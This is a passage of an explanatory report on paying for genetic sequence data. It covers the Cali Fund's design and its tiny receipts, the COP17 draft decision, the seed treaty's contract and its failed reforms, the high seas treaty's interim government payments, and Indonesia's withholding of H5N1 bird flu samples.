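At least half of the fund should support needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify themselves. But governments qualified this with "where appropriate" and "subject to national circumstances and national legislation". They also agreed that the money could go either through government authorities or directly to institutions the communities choose. CBD's guide for governments is firmer than the decision, saying that the money should go directly to communities. This difference matters most to communities that their governments do not recognise.

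The rest is for developing countries and countries in transition from planned to market economies. It is mainly for conservation, with some for research and for training and equipment to produce and use sequence data. The UN's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office holds the money. A Steering Committee oversees the fund on behalf of the Conference. It has 15 members from governments, seven from indigenous peoples and local communities, and two from UN bodies. Companies have two observer seats but no vote on how the committee uses their payments.

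Decision 16/2 keeps the databases open. Their operators should tell users that making money from the data may require a payment, and tell depositors to comply with the relevant access rules. They should also require depositors to give the country of origin if they know it, and ask them to indicate that nothing prohibits sharing the sequence. Operators do not have to record who downloads what, so nobody can use their records to work out which companies should pay.

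### Which words bind

The strength of each provision depends on its verb, and the verbs get weaker as they approach anyone who could make a company pay.

| Who | What governments agreed they would do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies in the listed sectors | Pay 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | "should contribute" |
| Database operators | Inform users and collect the country of origin | "should" |
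| Member governments that fund or host databases | See that the operators carry this out | "should ensure" |
| Non-members that fund or host databases, such as the United States | The same | "are encouraged to ensure" |
| All governments, members or not | Adopt measures that give companies a reason to pay | "are invited to take" |
| Governments with their own rules on sequence data | Adjust them so that nobody faces two claims | "are invited to align" |
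| The fund | Give a certificate to each company that pays as the rules provide | "will receive" |

The words "will" and "must" appear mainly where the Conference instructs its own bodies. For example, the mechanism "must respect" the rights of indigenous peoples, and the Conference "will establish" thresholds and rates at COP17. No company has to pay, and no government has to require payment. Only national law could have created such a duty, and governments agreed merely to invite such laws. Climate Action Network's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed* criticised this as COP16 ended, noting that contributions remained voluntary and the rates only indicative.

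### What the fund has received

Dwyer's *Revealed* (2025), written for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reported that the fund could generate billions of pounds a year. A preparatory document for the fund mentioned one billion dollars a year, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Straits Times.

When the fund opened in Rome in February 2025, a spokesperson for the Convention thought the first contributions might come that spring. In August Dwyer found that no company had paid anything. TierraViva AI, a British start-up, made the first payment, of 1,000 dollars, on 19 November 2025, during the COP30 climate summit. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* quotes a British government press release that called the payment a "major milestone". By October 2026 two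 more companies had paid, Prozomix of Britain 5,000 dollars and E-BIOM of Belgium 1,085. Two others had pledged a further 3,571 dollars between them.

In twenty months, the fund had collected about seven dollars for every million it might have raised in a single year. If the three companies paid at the indicative rates, the largest contributor had sales of 5 million dollars or profit of 500,000 dollars, a tenth of the thresholds in Decision 16/2. Companies that small would not have been expected to pay. The fund had therefore probably received money only from small firms that chose to contribute, and none from the large companies it was designed for.

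Governments have meanwhile paid to set up the mechanism. The COP17 President's draft decision on sequence data, published by the CBD, thanks Germany, Norway, Britain and the EU for financing this work. Under decision 16/2, the fund was supposed to cover its own running costs. One in-person meeting of its 24-member Steering Committee has probably cost more than companies have paid into it.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that the small sum alone does not show whether the mechanism has failed. Twenty months is a short time for a UN fund, and companies plan their budgets a year ahead. But the lack of even one large contributor is harder to explain by a slow start, because the amounts are small for such companies and the first to pay would have won a good deal of praise.

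### Why companies have not paid

The simplest explanation for the low payments is that companies don't have to pay. Landry argues that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. If a detergent firm pays 2 million dollars for a certificate and its main rival pays nothing, both can still search GenBank, and the rival has 2 million dollars more to spend. Companies also paid little under an older treaty on crop seeds, which relied largely on voluntary payments.

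Governments could remove this problem by requiring all their large firms to pay. But in October 2026, Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging contributions or was even discussing one. Governments may be hesitating for the same reason as companies. A country that charged its own drug makers would put them at a small disadvantage against foreign competitors, while most of the money would go to conservation abroad.

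Companies talk more about legal uncertainty. In an interview published in September 2025, the Convention's executive secretary told Carbon Pulse, an environmental markets news service, that unresolved issues made companies reluctant to go first (*First pledges to Cali Fund expected before COP17, UN biodiversity boss says*). The main unresolved issue is the risk of paying twice. For each year a company pays in line with the rules, it should receive a certificate that protects it from further demands for money, but only for sequence data "within the scope of the multilateral mechanism". The decision also leaves national laws unchanged and only invites governments to align them.

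The detergent firm could therefore pay its 2 million dollars, receive its certificate, and still face a claim from the country with the hot springs, which never promised to honour the certificate. The country might argue that the sequence falls outside the mechanism because the university had no right to publish the genome. Or it might apply its own law, as India's patent office did over the malaria parasite sequence. Companies may also come to owe separate payments under other treaties. Decision 16/2 includes a commitment to avoid this "stacking of obligations", but no treaty body can do so alone.

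This fear is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation. The certificate is valuable only to a company that expects a claim, and when legal scholars surveyed national laws for the CBD in 2020, no country reported having received any money from the use of sequence data. A company that works only from public databases has rarely had much to fear, and it might well decide not to pay for a certificate even if every government recognised it.

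Another complaint is that the rates apply to a company's total profit or revenue, including sales of products developed without sequence data. If only 100 million dollars of the detergent firm's 2 billion in sales came from enzymes found in databases, a charge on those products alone would be 100,000 dollars instead of 2 million. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, the drug industry's global body, told AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and relies on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. It may have meant that much drug research starts from human genes, which the Convention does not cover.

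The current rule does give companies on the borderline a strong reason to decide that they use no relevant sequences. A company that uses a single one for a minor product should pay on everything it sells, while a company that uses none pays nothing. But charging only for products that depend on sequence data would bring back the tracing problem that led governments to choose a common pool, and in practice the fund would have to take companies' word for which products those were. This charge would also raise much less. If a twentieth of sales counted, as in the detergent example, collecting 150 million dollars would require payments from companies with 3 trillion dollars of total sales.

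The United States is not a party to the Convention, which is a further obstacle. Decision 16/2 invites non-members as well as members to encourage their companies to pay, but an American administration has no treaty commitment to do so. European and Japanese companies could reasonably expect to pay while their American rivals do not. Still, American absence does not explain why companies in member countries have paid almost nothing, or why no member country has legislated. It may also matter less than it first appears, because a member country could charge all companies, including American ones, on what they sell in its market.

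Vishaish Uppal, a director at WWF-India, said the main hurdle companies seem to raise is whether safeguards exist for how the fund's money is used. As of October 2026, governments had not yet adopted a formula for dividing the fund, and each recipient country was to name its own body to receive and distribute its share. Companies could fairly call these arrangements incomplete, although few demand similar assurances before paying taxes.

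All of these explanations come from companies or people who deal with them, and nobody has tested them against each other. A company that would prefer not to pay under any design has good reason to cite uncertainty, because that sounds better than reluctance and keeps negotiations going. If governments fixed the certificate and left payment voluntary, they would find out how much the uncertainty had mattered. The argument about competitors gives some reason to expect only a modest improvement.

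### Replies from provider countries and campaigners

Provider countries see the certificate differently. Once a company has a sequence, the only real leverage left to a government that claims sovereignty over its genetic resources is its own law, including the power to refuse a patent or block a product. A certificate that ended all further claims would remove that leverage in return for a share of a fund that holds 7,085 dollars. India's late amendments in Cali were meant to preserve sovereign rights, and the final text recalls those rights and leaves national measures intact. From India's perspective, the companies have the order backwards because they want governments to give up their claims first and offer to consider paying afterwards.

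Companies are reluctant to pay into the fund until governments recognise the certificate, and governments have little reason to recognise it until the fund has money to share. Either side could break this deadlock by moving first, but each has a fair reason to wait.

Campaigners complain that governments asked for too little. The Convention's members hoped to raise billions of dollars, but in the spring of 2026 Inf'OGM found a single payment of 1,000 dollars, which it called more symbolic than financial. Third World Network has pressed for databases to be accountable for their users, so that someone could see who is benefiting. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the mechanism must not become another route for commercialising the Global South's genetic resources without consent or fair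 benefit-sharing. It also wanted provider countries, indigenous peoples and local communities to have a say in how people produce and use sequence data.

Indigenous groups were more supportive of the mechanism but worried that the details could erode what they had won. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity told a CBD meeting in Nairobi in August 2026 that it welcomed the proposed text for COP17, but that some parts left out elements of what governments had agreed in Cali. It asked for clarifications as safeguards. For these groups, the half share is the main gain of the process, and each redraft could weaken it.

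Companies and campaigners want conflicting changes. Companies ask for a smaller payment base, a stronger certificate and an end to national claims. Campaigners ask for firm obligations, a way to see who uses the data, and continued control for provider countries. Mandatory payment is perhaps the only measure that would address a complaint from each side, because it would raise the money campaigners want and stop companies' competitors from avoiding the charge. But it depends on governments with large industries, and they have so far shown no sign of adopting it.

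Some governments have tried persuasion. In the final draft of a joint statement, dated 18 June 2026, the governments in Friends of the Cali Fund (2026) pledged to promote the fund and motivate companies to contribute. They also committed to avoid duplicating demands where national rules already cover sequence data, and to avoid stacking obligations across treaties. Carbon Pulse's *Group of countries seeks stronger business role in Cali Fund* reported that eight countries and the EU called for governments and business to work together to unlock contributions, at the time of London's climate week. The joint statement addresses companies' complaint about paying twice, but its governments did not promise to pass any law that would make companies pay. Governments with strong national claims would also have to adopt the same approach before a company could rely on it, and eight countries and the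 EU are a small part of a treaty with 196 members.

### COP17 in Yerevan

Governments met again in October 2026 in Yerevan, Armenia, with tasks left over from Cali. They were supposed to settle the thresholds and rates, adopt a formula for dividing the money, and consider a charge based on products and services.

Rich countries also missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), and delegates pointed to a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030. In 2022 governments had hoped that payments for sequence data would help fill such gaps.

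Late in the second week, the main disagreements on sequence data were still unresolved. The COP17 President asked ministers in *Ministerial Consultation*, a letter inviting them to a meeting on 28 October, whether the fund should start operating immediately, with a review in two years, or wait until governments had refined its rules. He also asked whether companies should pay on their total revenue or be allowed to count only products that use sequence data, whether certificates should be issued immediately or later, and whether the experts' formula for dividing the money should apply immediately. The environment ministers of Zimbabwe and Norway led the talks.

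Carbon Brief reports that governments approved all the major negotiating texts on 31 October. The sequence data terms described here come from the draft decision that the President submitted, and the adopted text may differ in places.

The draft reaffirms rates of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, still as indicative figures. Under decision 16/2, the Conference was to establish thresholds and rates at COP17. The draft instead takes note of a study on them and passes it to a later meeting of the Convention's implementation body. It invites views on the narrower charge that companies wanted, based on products and services, and orders a study of that option, but leaves the current charge unchanged. It also seeks views on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means, two years after governments asked companies to pay for such use.

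The draft would let the Steering Committee issue annual certificates "on a transitional basis", as those who wanted to start now had hoped, to encourage contributions and gain experience before a review at COP18. Only companies that pay money under the agreed rates would receive one. The committee still has to work out the certificate's wording, legal effect and scope, and governments are to report what they would need to do, including in their own legislation, to give it force. Until governments do so, a transitional certificate shows that a company has paid but gives it little legal protection against, for example, a claim from the country with the hot springs. It may still help a company show customers or investors that it takes part.

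A new working group, open to all member states, would develop the mechanism further and report to COP18, "subject to the availability of resources". It would consider the product-based charge and its links with the certificates. People who want a better-designed fund can reasonably welcome this work, but it also gives hesitant companies another reason to wait, since the amount they should pay might fall in two years.

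The draft is strictest on paying money out. Governments would not adopt a permanent formula until COP18. Before then the Steering Committee could distribute money only if the fund reached 150 million dollars, about 21,000 times what it held in October 2026. If it did reach that sum, the draft's interim rules would divide it as follows:

| Recipients | Share of the fund | Amount from 150 million dollars |
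|---|---|---|
| Developing and transition countries, in equal parts | 10% | 15 million |
| The same countries, with more for those with lower incomes | 5% | 7.5 million |
| The same countries, by an index of their biodiversity | 35% | 52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | 45% | 67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | 5% | 7.5 million |

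None of these shares depends on how many sequences came from a country, although decision 16/2 had listed geographical origin among its criteria and Scholz and colleagues had proposed rewarding countries that added data. The omission is practical because most database entries lack a country of origin. It also means the country with the hot springs would receive the same amount whether its microbes had produced a profitable enzyme or nobody had ever sampled them. The interim formula resembles company-funded conservation aid more than payment for a resource, even though the draft emphasises that the Cali Fund is a benefit-sharing fund.

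The threshold of 150 million dollars is far more than is needed to make payouts worthwhile. Some minimum is justified, since dividing a few thousand dollars among well over a hundred countries would cost more than it delivered. The high threshold also makes it harder for the fund to recruit contributors. Companies want to see how the money will be used before they contribute, and a small, well-run project in one or two communities might have reassured them. Under the draft, the fund cannot pay for such a project before COP18 unless companies have already paid in 150 million dollars.

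CBD's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists nearly 2 billion dollars of new biodiversity funding but does not mention the Cali Fund. The largest items it names are 560 million dollars for the Global Environment Facility, which distributes grants from donor governments, and its biodiversity fund, and 500 million through a species recovery alliance. At COP18 in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028, governments are due to review whether the mechanism works. The authority to make early payments would expire at the end of that meeting.

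## Sequence data in the seed treaty and the high seas treaty

Compulsory payment might not have filled the Cali Fund. Since 2006, a contract under an older treaty, on crop seeds, has obliged some companies to pay, but companies have paid less than a million dollars under it. The treaty's members have twice tried and failed to extend the contract to sequence data. A newer treaty, on life in the high seas, covered such data from the start. Its negotiators finished the text in 2023, seven years after the quarrel over sequence data began. They postponed deciding what companies should pay and charged governments in the meantime.

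### The seed treaty's standard contract

A wheat breeder may cross lines whose ancestors came from a dozen countries, and bargaining with each country over every cross would be impractical. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the plant treaty), which FAO's members adopted in 2001, therefore created a common pool of plant genetic resources. The pool covers 35 genera of food crops and 29 species of forage plant, but not soybeans or tomatoes. The treaty took effect in 2004 and had 155 members by late 2025.

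Anyone who wants a sample from the pool accepts the same contract. Under the *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* used by IPK, a German seed bank, the bank supplies the seed free or at cost and does not have to track each sample. The recipient may use it only for research, breeding and training in food and agriculture, so the detergent firm could not take seed from the pool to look for enzymes. FAO, acting for the treaty's members as a whole, can demand information from a recipient and start a dispute that ends in binding arbitration, a power that nobody has under the Cali mechanism.

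A company must pay if it sells a new variety that incorporates material from the pool and restricts others from using that variety for further research and breeding, for example with a patent. It then owes 1.1% of its sales of the variety, less 30%, or 0.77%. If other breeders may use the variety freely, the contract only encourages payment, on the reasoning that a breeder who leaves a variety open has already given something back.

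A company can instead pay 0.5% of its sales of the whole crop for ten years, whether or not its varieties contain anything from the pool. A firm that sells 100 million dollars of wheat seed a year, 10 million of it from a patented variety bred with pool material, would owe 77,000 dollars a year under the ordinary rule and 500,000 under the crop-wide one. The crop-wide option is cheaper only if such varieties make up more than about 65% of the firm's sales of that crop.

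Both charges apply to seed. A miller or baker who buys the harvested grain owes nothing, although people spend far more on food than on seed.

### What companies and governments have paid

The money goes to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports projects with small farmers in developing countries. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) breaks down everything the fund had received by 16 May 2025:

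| Source | US dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Member governments and the European Commission, voluntarily | 33,118,873 | 90% |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency | 1,500,000 | 4.1% |
| Seed industry associations, voluntarily | 1,401,929 | 3.8% |
| Users of the pool, under the contract | 824,680 | 2.2% |
| Others | 7,952 | 0.02% |

Governments gave about forty dollars for every dollar that came from users. One Dutch vegetable seed company, Nunhems, paid 89% of the user money. If it paid at the 0.77% rate, its $732,301 corresponds to about $95 million in sales over several years. Norway and Italy supplied about two-thirds of the government money. The United States, Japan and Britain do not appear among the donors.

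The fund has nonetheless invested 35 million dollars in 108 projects in 78 countries since 2009, according to FAO's *The Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025). In 2009, members set a target of raising 116 million dollars by the end of 2014, but the fund had collected less than a third of that by 2025.

User payments have fallen short partly because plant breeding is slow, since a sample may take ten years or more to become a commercial variety. European members said the first company payment under the contract came in June 2018, according to *8th Session of the Governing Body of the International Treaty* (2019), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. Breeders also have lawful ways to avoid the charge altogether, so delay doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

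The simplest way for a company to avoid paying is to leave its variety open to other breeders. Plant breeders' rights, a common alternative to patents, generally stop competitors from selling a protected variety but let them breed with it. A company that relies on these rights can therefore use the treaty's pool, keep rivals from copying its seed and owe nothing. A company can also avoid the pool by working from its own collections or from countries outside the treaty. Many members had placed no material in the pool by 2019, and the governing body asked the treaty's staff to find out why.

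Sequence data provides another way around the contract. The contract defines genetic material as plant material "containing functional units of heredity", the same wording that caused the dispute under the Convention. A product counts as incorporating a sample if breeding records show that it descends from the sample or had one of the sample's genes inserted. Suppose a researcher obtains barley from the pool, finds a gene that protects it from a fungus and publishes the sequence. A seed company could then edit its own barley to match the published sequence without receiving a sample or accepting the contract. Publishing the sequence would comply with the contract, which requires recipients to share non-confidential results of research on the material.

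Down To Earth's *Digital genetics threatens seed sovereignty and farmers’ rights, UN rapporteur cautions* reports critics' charge that companies already use sequence data to claim intellectual property without sharing benefits with farming communities. The risk is real, but it can hardly be the main reason payments have been low so far, because users paid almost nothing in the contract's first decade, before gene editing had reached commercial breeding. Extending the contract to sequence data while keeping the exemption for open varieties might therefore have raised little money.

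### The collapse in Rome, 2019

Members understood that the exemption was a problem, and in 2013 they set up a working group to increase payments from users. In the talks that followed, developing countries wanted compulsory payments, preferably through a subscription that gave a company access to the whole pool. Developed countries, whose seed industries wanted more material, asked for a longer list of crops in return.

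By June 2019 negotiators were close to agreeing on the trade. They had tentatively agreed to open the pool to all food and farm plants in public collections under government control, with exemptions for a limited number of native species, and had made progress on the subscription. Four months later the working group met again to settle the payment rates and sequence data, but it could not resolve the differences between developed and developing countries, according to IISD (2019), the institute that publishes the Bulletin.

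When the governing body met in Rome that November, Canada, Argentina and others repeated the dispute from the Convention over whether the rules covered information as well as material. The African Union said that developing countries would not make their crops openly available through sequencing in return for a small part of the seed industry's gains. Its concern was reasonable, because if a larger pool led to more sequencing, and sequence data was free to use, the countries supplying the crops would be helping companies avoid the newly agreed payments.

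Norway suggested, as a middle course, that the treaty's existing rules on commercial benefits could cover information derived from a sample as well as the sample itself. That reading would have bound a company that received seed, sequenced it and worked from the data, but not one that only downloaded a sequence.

On the last day the chair presented a package that left the implications of sequence data for later study. Developing countries rejected it as unbalanced and complained that it had come too late to review. Several developed countries then opposed any further meetings of the working group. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, everyone had by then accepted that payments must be compulsory, and agreement on rates was emerging. The disagreement over sequence data therefore also blocked a reform of the rules for physical seed that would have helped the fund.

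### The second failure, in Lima

Members restarted the working group in 2022, and it met four more times in 2024 and 2025. By the time the governing body gathered in Lima on 24 November 2025, there had been 14 meetings since the process began. Members still disagreed over the list of crops, the form and rate of payment, and sequence data.

Most developing countries were now uncomfortable with opening the pool to all crops, which they saw as a threat to their sovereignty, and one region wanted any expansion to be voluntary. Most developing countries also favoured a subscription for everyone, while many developed countries wanted companies to remain free to take single samples on separate terms. The rates that regions proposed sometimes differed by a factor of ten. Many developed countries objected that nobody had defined "sequence data" and opposed putting the term in the contract.

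Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025) describes how the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, tried to save the process on the final evening. He proposed that members adopt a revised contract at once and settle its rates, its payment thresholds and the longer crop list at their next session. An advisory group would look into sequence data. His proposal included a suggestion that subscription payments might count as payment for using sequence data.

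For developed countries, this kept a deal possible. Developing countries would have had to accept a new contract without knowing what companies would pay under it, and with no compulsory charge for sequence data. They also received the text in the evening, in English only, after days of closed talks. India opposed it on behalf of Asia's developing countries, Latin America and the Near East, and Uganda opposed it on behalf of Africa. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), written for Third World Network, called it a proposal that clearly favoured developed countries. *Is Multilateralism Dead?*, in the trade magazine Seed World, regretted that governments had left without an agreement the world urgently needed.

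Members took note of the chair's proposal but did not adopt it, so the 2006 contract stays in force. Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end* reports that further meetings would take up the issue before the next session, but the Bulletin records no agreement to hold them. The United States had said it had no mandate to continue unless members adopted the proposed contract. Members agreed to smaller steps, including a technical study of whether the treaty's information system could handle sequence data and a workshop on what the Cali decision means for food and farming.

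The workshop's subject is difficult because Decision 16/2 leaves out sequence data that another benefit-sharing treaty covers, yet the plant treaty has no payment rule for such data. A breeder that downloads a wheat sequence may not know whether it should pay into either fund.

### How the high seas treaty handles a deep-sea microbe

The high seas treaty, an agreement under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, took effect on 17 January 2026. It covers ocean life beyond national jurisdiction, which mostly means waters more than 200 nautical miles from any coast and the seabed beyond countries' continental shelves. No government owns the organisms there, so none can require a permit or sign a contract as the provider. This made sequence data easier to include in the treaty, because no country had to give up a sovereign claim and there was no existing contract limited to physical samples.

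Suppose a university plans to collect a heat-loving bacterium from a deep-sea vent in this area. Its government must ensure that the university tells the treaty's online clearing-house where and why it will sample and how it will manage the data, six months before collection or as early as possible. The clearing-house issues an identifier for the batch. Within a year of collection, the university must report where it has stored the samples and where it has deposited, or will deposit, the sequences.

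Once someone begins research and development on the bacterium or its sequence, their government must ensure that both go into publicly accessible collections and databases within three years, or as soon as they become available. Open data is one of the benefits that members of this treaty owe each other, along with access to samples, training and technology.

If the detergent firm downloads the vent bacterium's sequence and makes an enzyme from it, its government must require it to report the resulting patents and products. Once the enzyme is on the market, the report should include sales figures if they are available. For sequence data, the reporting requirement applies only "where practicable". The batch identifier should help, since it shows where the organism came from when a sequence carries it. But companies can still search private copies of the databases unseen, so governments would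 mostly depend on what companies chose to report.

Each developed country that has joined must pay into a special fund every year, but the firm does not yet owe any money. Harvard University's *Monetary benefit sharing* gives the rate as 50% of the country's assessed contribution to the treaty's budget. If developed countries owed 8 million dollars towards that budget, they would pay another 4 million into the fund, regardless of how much companies made from selling deep-sea enzymes. The treaty does not define "developed" countries, which could cause arguments over rich states such as Singapore that negotiate alongside developing ones.

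These payments continue until the members' conference decides how to share monetary benefits. The treaty's options include payments when a product reaches a set stage, a percentage of sales, and a regular fee based on a country's overall level of activity. If members cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can decide. That procedure might have produced a result in Lima. A government that dislikes the decision can delay applying it to itself for up to four years, but keeps paying the interim contribution during that time.

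The special fund will help developing countries carry out the treaty, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat (2026). Its income should be more dependable than voluntary gifts, but it could not start at once. When the treaty took effect, *BBNJ treaty enters into force* (2026), from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), noted that the money was committed but could not flow until governments had set up the fund's management and banking. The contribution is also a share of a budget that the first conference has to adopt, so governments could not calculate what they owed until then. In May 2026, UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) still listed financial questions for that conference, which the treaty requires within a year of its entry into force.

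### Who should pay, and when to decide

| | Plant treaty | High seas treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pay | Companies that accepted the contract | Governments of developed members, for now |
| What triggers payment | Selling a variety that contains pool material and that others may not freely breed with | Membership of the treaty |
| Sequence data | No payment rule | Covered from the start |
| Timing | Rules came after decades of commercial breeding | Reporting rules came early, and company payments are still undecided |
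| Known receipts | 36.9 million dollars by May 2025, of which 0.8 million from users | None could fall due before the first conference adopted a budget |

In practice, governments pay under both treaties. The plant treaty's members intended to charge companies but ended up relying on donors, with Norway and Italy paying most of the bill. The high seas negotiators made government payments mandatory, which spreads the cost more evenly. Mandatory government payments also remove the need to trace an enzyme to a sequence, and companies don't have to worry that their rivals aren't paying.

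The drawback is that taxpayers pay while a company that profits from a deep-sea gene keeps the whole gain. The fund's income also does not grow with commercial use, so developing countries would gain nothing extra from a very successful product. A finance ministry may see the contribution as much like aid, and a government in financial difficulty could fall behind on it. Government money can be unreliable without a firm duty to pay. Contributions to the plant treaty's core budget, for example, are only indicative, and Denmark, speaking for the European group in Lima, said that only 64% of members contributed.

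Timing helped the high seas negotiators somewhat, because few firms had much to lose from new rules. Plant breeders had exchanged seed commercially for generations before the 2001 seed treaty, and each later reform threatened somebody's business. Companies had also developed products from marine organisms by 2023, but databases often do not show which of those organisms came from beyond national waters. The high seas treaty also applies to new uses of samples and sequences collected before it took effect, unless a government opted out when it joined.

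But negotiators used this early start mainly for reporting and open data. They left it to a later conference to set the rate that companies should pay, though the plant treaty's members have failed to revise their own rate since 2013. By the time of that conference, some companies may have products to defend from such payments. The interim arrangement has no end date, so governments with large biotechnology industries may also prefer to keep paying a modest, predictable contribution themselves.

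## Indonesia's bird flu viruses and the 2011 influenza framework

Rules for sharing influenza viruses have raised several hundred million dollars, while the seed treaty's contract brought in less than a million from companies in almost two decades. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the influenza rules in 2011, after Indonesia stopped sending WHO's laboratories samples of a dangerous bird flu virus around the end of 2006.

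### How flu vaccines depend on shared viruses

Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so manufacturers have to keep updating their vaccines and rely on a network of public laboratories to do it. WHO coordinates the network, which is now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. National laboratories take samples from patients and send some of them to a few specialist centres, which in 2007 were in the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain. The centres track how the viruses are changing and whether drugs still work against them. They also prepare candidate vaccine viruses, which are strains adapted to grow well in eggs or cell cultures.

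Before 2011, companies received these viruses free. Countries had shared samples this way for about 50 years, though no treaty required it. Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, estimated that companies typically made 250 to 300 million vaccine doses a year, most of them for people in developed countries.

The laboratories also watch for viruses that could cause a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. In the mid-2000s scientists worried most about H5N1, a bird flu virus that occasionally infected people and killed up to 70% of them, but rarely spread between people. A few mutations might have let it spread more easily, and laboratories needed fresh samples to spot them.

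### Why Indonesia stopped sending viruses

Indonesia identified its first human H5N1 cases in July 2005 and began sending specimens to two laboratories in the network, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Hong Kong University. Four Indonesian scientists and officials, including the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, later published their reasons for stopping the shipments. *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), from CIDRAP News, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, summarises those reasons.

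Some of the complaints were about scientific conduct. From April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesian colleagues co-authorship only when a manuscript was nearly finished. According to the Indonesian officials, WHO had promised in its March 2005 guidance that its laboratories would seek permission before publishing and would not pass viruses outside the network without the supplying country's consent.

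Late in 2006, a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus that Indonesia had given to WHO. Our World Is Not for Sale, a network that campaigns on trade, identifies the company as CSL. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) reports that WHO also acknowledged patent applications on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses, made without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Supari expected companies to sell the resulting vaccines back to Indonesia at high prices. "Poorer countries shouldn't become a commercial target," she said, in a remark reprinted in CIDRAP News' *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples*. Her government wanted a guaranteed share in whatever came of its viruses.

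According to Oneindia (2007), CSL replied that a virus has no territorial origin and mutates all the time. This is a fair argument against ownership, similar to the difficulty with soil bacteria that live in several countries. But constant mutation also gave Indonesia its leverage, because the samples the network already held went out of date. Most human cases since January 2006 had occurred in Indonesia, so no other country could supply the viruses that mattered most. WHO's laboratories would need new samples from Indonesia for as long as people there kept falling ill.

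Publishing sequences did not remove this leverage at the time, because laboratories still wanted the virus itself. In 2006, after critics accused Indonesia of showing its genetic data only to a small circle of laboratories, the government decided that the H5N1 sequences should go into GenBank. When Indonesia sent three samples in May 2007, WHO official David Heymann complained that they tested positive for the virus's genetic material but contained no living virus, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO: Indonesia's withholding of viruses endangers world* (2007).

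Indonesia still shared some samples during its refusal, and several attempts to end the refusal failed. Supari and Heymann announced a settlement in February 2007 that soon fell apart. Indonesia also agreed to give samples to the drug company Baxter in return for vaccine technology and expertise. The United States and Japan provided 18 million dollars to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine capacity and stockpiles, but this did not change Indonesia's position. In September 2007 Indonesia shared samples from two fatal cases in Bali. According to Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists*, it released more in February 2008, reportedly because the president had reacted to Supari's accusation that the United States was misusing the samples.

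### Arguments over the refusal

Heymann accused Indonesia of "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk". Without current virus samples, laboratories might not notice that H5N1 had begun to adapt to people. He added that Indonesians would suffer too, because vaccines would not match the strains infecting them. The charge is hard to dismiss, because nobody could know in 2007 whether H5N1 would start to spread easily between people, and a delay in noticing could have killed people in countries that had no part in the dispute.

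Indonesia did offer samples to groups that promised not to use them commercially, CIDRAP News reported in *Indonesia to resume sharing H5N1 samples with WHO* (2007). This would have allowed some monitoring, but WHO's laboratories are also meant to supply viruses to vaccine makers, so they could not accept the condition without changing how they worked.

The legal arguments were more evenly balanced. The International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks, require governments to give WHO "public health information" about serious events. The United States argued that the revised version, which took effect in June 2007, required every country to share viruses without preconditions. Indonesia replied that a virus is not information. Fidler sets out both readings and finds support for Indonesia's in the drafting history, where negotiators had listed information and samples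 separately. The two sides in effect switched positions in the later dispute over sequence data, when provider countries treated material and information alike.

Indonesia also relied on the Convention, claiming sovereignty over viruses found on its territory. The treaty's definition of genetic material supports this claim because it is broad enough to cover a virus. Fidler objects that governments wrote the Convention to protect resources that countries have conserved and used. H5N1 had invaded Indonesia, and everyone wanted to eradicate it. His objection is persuasive about the treaty's purpose, but WHO could not use it to obtain the viruses. Fidler concludes that possession mattered more than treaty interpretation, because those who needed the samples had to bargain with the country that held them.

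Indonesia's defenders could say that the old arrangement had endangered Indonesians too, by leaving them without vaccine. Experts had known about the shortage for years, and Fidler credits Indonesia's refusal to share its viruses with changing the politics of the issue. Garrett and Fidler called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous" but accepted that the complaint about vaccines was legitimate, and proposed resolving it with a stockpile of more than 500 million doses in Hong Kong. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* suggests that Supari's campaign was aimed partly at a domestic audience, and that Western governments feared setting a precedent by giving in to "viral blackmail".

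Hampton (2023), in *Equity in the pandemic treaty*, raises a deeper objection to trading viruses for medicine, arguing that fairness cannot depend on a transaction and that countries should separate access to pathogens from the sharing of benefits. A poor country with no outbreak has nothing to trade, but it may need vaccine just as badly when a pandemic arrives.

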